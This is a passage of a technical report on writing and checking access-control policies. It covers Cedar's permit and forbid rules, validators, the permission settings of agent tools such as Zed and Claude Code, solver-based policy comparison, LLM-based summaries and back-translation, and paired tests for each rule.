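Cedar has both permit and forbid rules but fixes how they combine. Cutler and colleagues designed it to replace permission checks scattered through program code. In their example, a to-do app refuses to show a list if the user isn't an administrator, isn't the list's owner, isn't one of its readers and isn't one of its editors. The code uses four nested negative tests, and Cutler and colleagues point out that a programmer could easily drop a "not". In Cedar, the same check becomes three permissions, one for administrators, one for owners, and one for readers and editors. None contains a negation, because Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits.

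Each Cedar rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`. It then specifies who is making the request, what they want to do and what they want to do it to, and it can end with further conditions. The decision for an action a is

allowed(a) ⇔ at least one `permit` rule matches a, and no `forbid` rule matches a.

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* illustrates this with a photo-sharing service. Jane has a rule that permits her friends to view the photos in one of her albums. The service has a rule of its own for everyone:

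```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    resource.tags.contains("private") &&
    !(resource in principal.account)
};
```

This bans people from doing anything with a private photo that isn't in their own account. Alice is one of Jane's friends and John isn't:

| Request | A `permit` matches | A `forbid` matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice views a photo of a flower | yes | no | allow |
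| John views the same photo | no | no | deny |
| Alice views a private photo of a receipt | yes | yes | deny |

In Cedar, Jane's `permit` can't override the service's `forbid`, so the receipt isn't exposed if she shares it by accident. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, so Cedar prevents ordering mistakes like those possible with OpenCode's git rules, which can be arranged in six ways. Cedar also has only one default, so an author can't misjudge which default applies in a particular file or mode.

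Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that a matching `forbid` always wins and that nothing runs without a matching `permit`. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, add a proof that reordering or duplicating rules doesn't change the decision. To check that the working software behaves like the model, they run both on millions of random inputs. These tests, together with others on parts of the software that have no model, uncovered 21 bugs.

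The proofs show that the software follows the procedure, but not that the people who write rules understand it. As evidence that they do, AWS cites more than a decade of experience with its older permission system, which combines rules in the same way, but it doesn't report how often customers got their rules wrong. Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar's readability with that of two other languages and called the result subjective. The closest experiment is Reeder and colleagues' study of file permissions, in which people did worse with the Windows procedure, where group bans are hard to override.

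That study also shows Cedar's main drawback. If the photo service wanted its support staff to see private photos, adding a `permit` for them would have no effect. Someone would have to add an exception to the `forbid`, usually with "not" or Cedar's keyword `unless`, which negates the condition that follows it. Cedar also returns only allow or deny, so an author who wants "ask" has to build it another way, such as with a condition that tests whether the user has confirmed the action.

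Cedar doesn't prevent inverted conditions. If the service's rule were missing its exclamation mark, which means "not", it would ban people from using their own private photos and would no longer stop Alice from viewing Jane's receipt.

### Rules that fail while Cedar is checking them

A misspelling can also stop a rule from working. Disselkoen and colleagues give the example of a condition that refers to `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner`. Evaluating the condition causes an error, so Cedar ignores the rule. This makes the policy stricter if the rule is a `permit`, but removes a ban if it is a `forbid`.

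Cedar comes with a validator that catches such mistakes before anyone uses the rules. The rule writer supplies a schema, which lists the types of users and resources, their attributes and the possible actions. The validator rejects any rule that refers to something the schema doesn't contain. It can also warn that a condition is always true or always false. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that rules accepted by the validator won't cause this kind of error, as long as requests match the schema. Somebody has to write the schema and keep it up to date, though.

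The validator also makes authors check that an optional attribute exists before they use it. This prevents the error but leaves a choice about polarity. Suppose some files have no owner, and an author wants to stop people from using files they don't own:

- `forbid` when the file has an owner and the owner is someone else
- `forbid` unless the file has an owner and the owner is this user

Both versions can pass the validator, and they have the same effect on every file that has an owner. If a file has no owner, the first version doesn't ban anyone from using it, while the second bans everyone.

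### Named outcomes and positive names

Zed replaced a true/false setting with one whose values are effects. The table shows the nearest equivalents for actions that no other rule covers:

| Old setting, `always_allow_tool_actions` | New setting, `default` | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | `"allow"` | the action runs |
| `false` | `"confirm"` | Zed asks |
| no equivalent | `"deny"` | Zed refuses |

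Someone could read "always allow: false" as "never allow" or as "don't always allow". The new values remove that ambiguity, and `"deny"` gives authors a third choice. Zed also lets authors set a separate default for each tool, so they can use `"allow"` for most tools and `"confirm"` for the terminal in the same file.

A small drawback is that authors have to learn each product's vocabulary, since "confirm" in Zed is "ask" in Claude Code. Zed also hasn't applied the idea everywhere. Its permission prompt has an option called "Always for" followed by the tool's name, which can set that tool's default to either allow or deny.

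Zed doesn't report whether the change reduced mistakes. The evidence for it is mostly experience with the alternative, such as the guide for companies that wrongly described `false` as blocking a command in VS Code, where it only makes the command require approval.

Positive names have better support, because Baron's experiment with `hasFruit` and `hasNoFruit` tested them directly, though with variables in short programs instead of settings.

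Products for agents still use negative names. Claude Code has a `disableAutoMode` setting that takes the value `"disable"`, like the one for bypass mode. In Zed, a skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, and its author sets `disable-model-invocation` to `true` to stop the model from loading it by itself. Designers may choose such names because software often treats a missing true/false setting as `false`, so a missing "disable" setting leaves the feature on, as most users expect. A setting whose values name the outcomes would avoid the problem. For example, `invoked-by` could take the values `"user"` and `"user-or-model"`, and the documentation could specify which applies if the setting is missing.

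### Rejecting rules the software can't use

The best evidence for rejecting invalid values is curl's repair, which protected existing programs even if nobody read the error. Invalid rules in a list are harder to handle because, as in Cedar, ignoring an allow rule is cautious but ignoring a deny rule is lenient. In settings files, Claude Code skips any rule that begins with `mcp__` and contains parentheses, even if it is a deny rule. According to Anthropic, it lists the skipped rule in a dialog at the start of an interactive session and in the output of `claude doctor`. An author who dismisses the dialog may continue without the ban.

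Claude Code also warns about a deny or ask rule that names an unknown tool. This is an easy mistake to make because the name on the screen isn't always the one that rules use. For example, the tool labelled "Stop Task" is `TaskStop` in a rule. The check skips names that contain an underscore or an asterisk, so a misspelled MCP tool name doesn't trigger the warning.

A stricter design would prevent the agent from starting while any deny rule is invalid. That would remove the risk of running without the ban, but one typo in a shared file could stop a whole team from working. As a compromise, the agent could start but ask for approval before every action until someone fixes the rule.

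No validator can catch a mistake that produces another valid rule. Zed warns that "a typo in a deny pattern blocks legitimate actions", but a typo can also allow actions the rule was meant to block. In Zed's notation, the deny pattern `\brm\b` matches the command `rm` but not the word "storm". Leaving out both `\b` markers would block commands that contain "storm", while typing `rn` instead of `rm` would produce a valid pattern that doesn't block `rm`.

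### Stricter syntax for permissions

Claude Code accepts some patterns in deny and ask rules that it doesn't accept in allow rules. An author can deny `mcp__*`, which covers every tool from every MCP server. If the same pattern is in an allow rule, Claude Code skips it. A pattern of this kind in an allow rule has to name one server, as in `mcp__github__get_*`. This limits the damage if an author puts a very broad rule in the wrong list:

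| Intended rule | Rule in the file | Result in Manual mode, if no other rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| deny `mcp__*` | allow `mcp__*` | Claude Code skips the rule and asks about calls |
| deny `mcp__github__*` | allow `mcp__github__*` | every call to that server runs |
| deny `Bash(git push *)` | allow `Bash(git push *)` | pushes run |
| allow `Bash(git log *)` | deny `Bash(git log *)` | Claude Code refuses the command |

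The first mistake leads to prompts instead of silent permission. The next two are narrow enough to be valid allow rules, so the syntax doesn't catch them. The last is an over-refusal, which the author will soon notice.

Claude Code accepts some risky allow rules for shell commands but warns about them. For example, it shows a warning at startup for `Bash(git * main)`. The asterisk takes the place of the git operation's name, so the rule allows any git operation whose command ends in "main", even though it looks like a rule about the main branch.

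In Claude Code, only deny and ask rules can test a single input to a tool, such as the model that a second agent will use. Anthropic explains that one unacceptable value can be enough reason to stop a call, but one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. Similarly, when a command has several parts, an allow rule has to cover every part that isn't already harmless, while a deny rule needs to match only one.

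The drawback of this design is that authors have to learn two sets of rules about patterns. Someone who deliberately moves `mcp__*` from the deny list to the allow list will keep getting prompts and may not know why. Anthropic argues for the design but gives no figures on how many mistakes it prevents.

### Finding an action on which two policies differ

The remaining methods check rules that someone has already written. To compare two policies, a program can turn each of them into a logical formula and give the formulas to a solver, which searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Write P₁(a) for "the first policy allows action a" and P₂(a) for the same statement about the second. The solver looks for an action that satisfies one of these:

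- P₁(a) and not P₂(a), an action that only the first policy allows
- P₂(a) and not P₁(a), an action that only the second policy allows

A solver can compare two policies by searching for an action that one allows and the other denies. If it finds one, the author gets a concrete example of the difference. If there is no such action in either direction, the two policies allow exactly the same actions. If the second policy allows some actions that the first denies, but the first allows none that the second denies, the second is more permissive.

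Margrave, which found the eight unintended changes in the grading policy, originally compared policies by turning them into decision diagrams. A later version used a solver. AWS built a solver-based tool, Zelkova, for its own access policies and has also released a free tool that compares sets of Cedar policies.

In Cutler and colleagues' to-do app example, one rule permits everyone to create lists and see which lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Someone tries to simplify these rules into a single permission with an exception for interns. The solver finds that an intern called Aaron could see which lists he owned under the old rules but can't under the new one. The exception covers both actions when it should cover only creating lists.

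The same method would catch an incorrectly moved "not". If someone rewrites "not (external and confidential)" as "not external and not confidential", a solver could return a counterexample such as a non-confidential email to an outsider, which satisfies the original condition but not the rewritten one. Unlike the developers in Baron and Feitelson's experiment, a solver reliably covers every case.

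It is also fast, taking an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve the policies that Cutler and colleagues tested. They proved on paper that the method finds a difference between two valid Cedar policies exactly when one exists. To make this possible, they left loops and some kinds of text search out of the language. Rego's more flexible design builds on Datalog, a language for which no program can settle every such comparison.

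The translation into formulas can contain mistakes. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that these can silently make an analysis unreliable and are hard to find by testing, so Cedar's developers have to prove each new analysis correct.

Two policies that allow the same actions now can allow different ones after a later change. Once someone corrects the exception in the to-do app, the simplified version allows the same actions as the original, but it has no ban. If the company then permits administrators to do everything, an intern who is also an administrator can create a list under the simplified version but not under the original.

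### Describing everything a policy permits

A comparison needs a second policy, which the author of a first draft doesn't have. Vatsa and colleagues, who described the musician's policy for songs and lyrics, built a tool called PolicySummarizer that describes the files a single policy makes available. It works in four steps:

1. It turns the policy into a formula and then into an automaton, a kind of flow chart that accepts exactly the file names the policy allows.
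2. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern that describes the same names.
3. A language model simplifies the pattern.
4. The tool checks the simplified pattern against the exact one and discards it if they differ too much.

The check counts the names that each pattern matches, up to a maximum length. If E is the set of names that match the exact pattern and S the set that match the simplified one, their similarity is

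J = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S|,

which is 1 if the two patterns match the same names and 0 if they have none in common. For the musician's policy, the exact pattern had over 4,000 characters. The model reduced it to `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, with a similarity of 1.

Across 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the average similarity was 0.93. For Amazon's 546 policies, the model produced a perfect match 497 times, but 27 of its patterns had no meaningful overlap with the exact pattern. The tool would reject those 27 and return the long pattern instead, which is accurate but almost unreadable. Vatsa and colleagues recommend accepting only perfect matches when the stakes are high.

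They also tested whether the summaries help people. Forty-one software engineers and graduate students answered questions about two sets of policies, first from the policy files alone and then with the tool:

| Task | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List all the storage paths a policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Name an allowed path outside the reports folder | 71% | 85% |
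| List the paths that a change added | 44% | 95% |
| List the paths that a change removed | 39% | 93% |

The difference in the second row could be chance. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the improvement probably came from seeing the policies twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone might have raised the last figure from 39% to about 70%. In the last two tasks, the policies looked different but allowed the same paths, so the correct answer was "none". The study therefore shows that people see changes that aren't there, but it didn't test whether they would spot a reversed rule.

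A summary should make some reversals obvious. If the musician had forgotten the "Not" in `NotResource`, an accurate summary could not consist of two short file patterns. But the tool currently summarises only the files, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake about who can read them or what else those readers can do.

Asking a language model to explain a policy is a poor way to check it. Vatsa and colleagues gave several 2025 reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The models described the policies fluently but correctly predicted the outcome of only 59% to 68% of requests.

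### Translating a rule back into English

If a rule began as an English sentence, a program can translate the rule back into English and compare the result with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* tests this for NGAC, a US standard for access rules. One call to a language model turns each sentence into a structured rule, and ordinary code writes that rule in English from a fixed template. A second call to a model checks whether the original sentence states the rule, using the new sentence, the original and the two sentences that came before the original. If the model finds no match, a person reviews the rule.

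To test the second model, the researchers inserted 650 errors into existing rules. It found 94.6% of them:

| Inserted error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 120 | 100% |
| Wrong response to an event | 50 | 100% |
| Wrong resource | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong person or role | 120 | 95.0% |
| Resource too broad | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |

Reversed permissions were therefore among the errors tested, and the model caught every one. With 120 cases, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.5%. The inserted errors reversed only the effects of rules and never added or removed a "not" in a condition.

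The model raised apparent false alarms on 4.5% of 691 rules that the researchers had left unchanged. The rate was 2.3% for permissions, 8.7% for prohibitions (two out of 23) and 25.9% for obligations, which require the system to do something after an event. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the researchers found what look like real mistakes in the flagged obligations.

They then ran the whole check on 714 sentences that their own system had translated. They had marked 31 of the translations as wrong without knowing which system produced them. The check sent 75 sentences to a reviewer, including 26 of the 31 errors. Of the other 49, 24 had a minor problem and 25 were correct.

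None of the 31 errors swapped permission and prohibition, so the perfect score for reversals comes only from inserted ones. In 18 of the 31 errors, the system had recorded a permission or duty only as a fact about what contains what. The check found 17 of these 18, mainly with simple text rules that don't use a model. Three of the five errors it missed had lost a condition, which can turn "students can register until Friday" into "students can register".

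The same model did the translation and the checking, so it could have repeated its own misreadings. A checker from another model family found 24 of the 31 errors, and the two checkers together missed only four.

Back-translation compares one rule with one sentence. It can't find a misjudged default or a later rule that overrides the one being checked, because the second model is given neither. It also depends on the sentence being correct. If the author wrote "no payment is too small to skip approval", the check can at best confirm the sentence's literal meaning, which isn't what the author meant.

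### Two tests for every rule

An author can check a short policy by hand. For each rule, they write down one action that must run and one that must not. Take this policy for an office agent, in software that refuses by default and always lets a ban prevail:

1. permit deleting a file in `project/`
2. forbid deleting a file in `project/backups/`
3. permit sending an email if the recipient is a colleague

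The table has two tests for each rule. The last three columns show what happens if someone reverses one rule, with the failed tests in bold:

| Rule | Action | Intended | Rule 2 with "not in" | Rule 2 with "permit" | Rule 3 with "not a colleague" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete `project/draft.txt` | run | **refused** | runs | runs |
| 1 | delete `personal/photo.jpg` | refuse | refused | refused | refused |
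| 2 | delete `project/notes.txt` | run | **refused** | runs | runs |
| 2 | delete `project/backups/monday.zip` | refuse | **runs** | **runs** | refused |
| 3 | email a colleague | run | runs | runs | **refused** |
| 3 | email an outsider | refuse | refused | refused | **runs** |

Inverting the condition of rule 2 makes three tests fail, including two for ordinary work, so someone would probably discover that mistake even without the tests. If the author instead writes "permit" where rule 2 should have "forbid", everything the agent is supposed to do still works. Only the test for deleting a backup fails, and nobody would try that in normal use.

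A good test of a ban uses a forbidden action that another rule would permit if the ban weren't there. Deleting `personal/backups/old.zip` would be a useless test of rule 2. No rule permits deleting anything in `personal/`, so the software would refuse with or without the ban.

The same six tests can also reveal that the author has misunderstood how the software applies the rules. If the software allows unlisted actions by default, the agent can delete the photo and email the outsider. If it applies the first matching rule, rule 1 lets the agent delete the backup. To catch these mistakes, the author has to run the tests in the real software, with dummy files and addresses. The dummies are needed even in AWS's `LOG_ONLY` mode, because that mode doesn't block anything.

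The person who knows what the rules are for should fill in the "Intended" column before reading the code. Otherwise the tests could repeat the code's mistakes, as they could in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy didn't measure how many reversed rules such pairs of tests catch, so this method is supported by the logic of the table rather than by an experiment.

A condition that combines several facts needs more than two tests. "Allow if the recipient is a colleague or the message is not confidential" needs four, one for each combination of its two facts, and a condition with n yes-or-no facts needs up to 2ⁿ. For more than a handful of facts, a solver is more practical.

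Tests of a numeric limit should include the limit itself and values on either side of it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which the requirement is to permit refunds of "$500 or less", but the code checks whether the amount is less than 500. Tests with refunds of $100 and $900 would both pass, but a test with a refund of exactly $500 would reveal the mistake.
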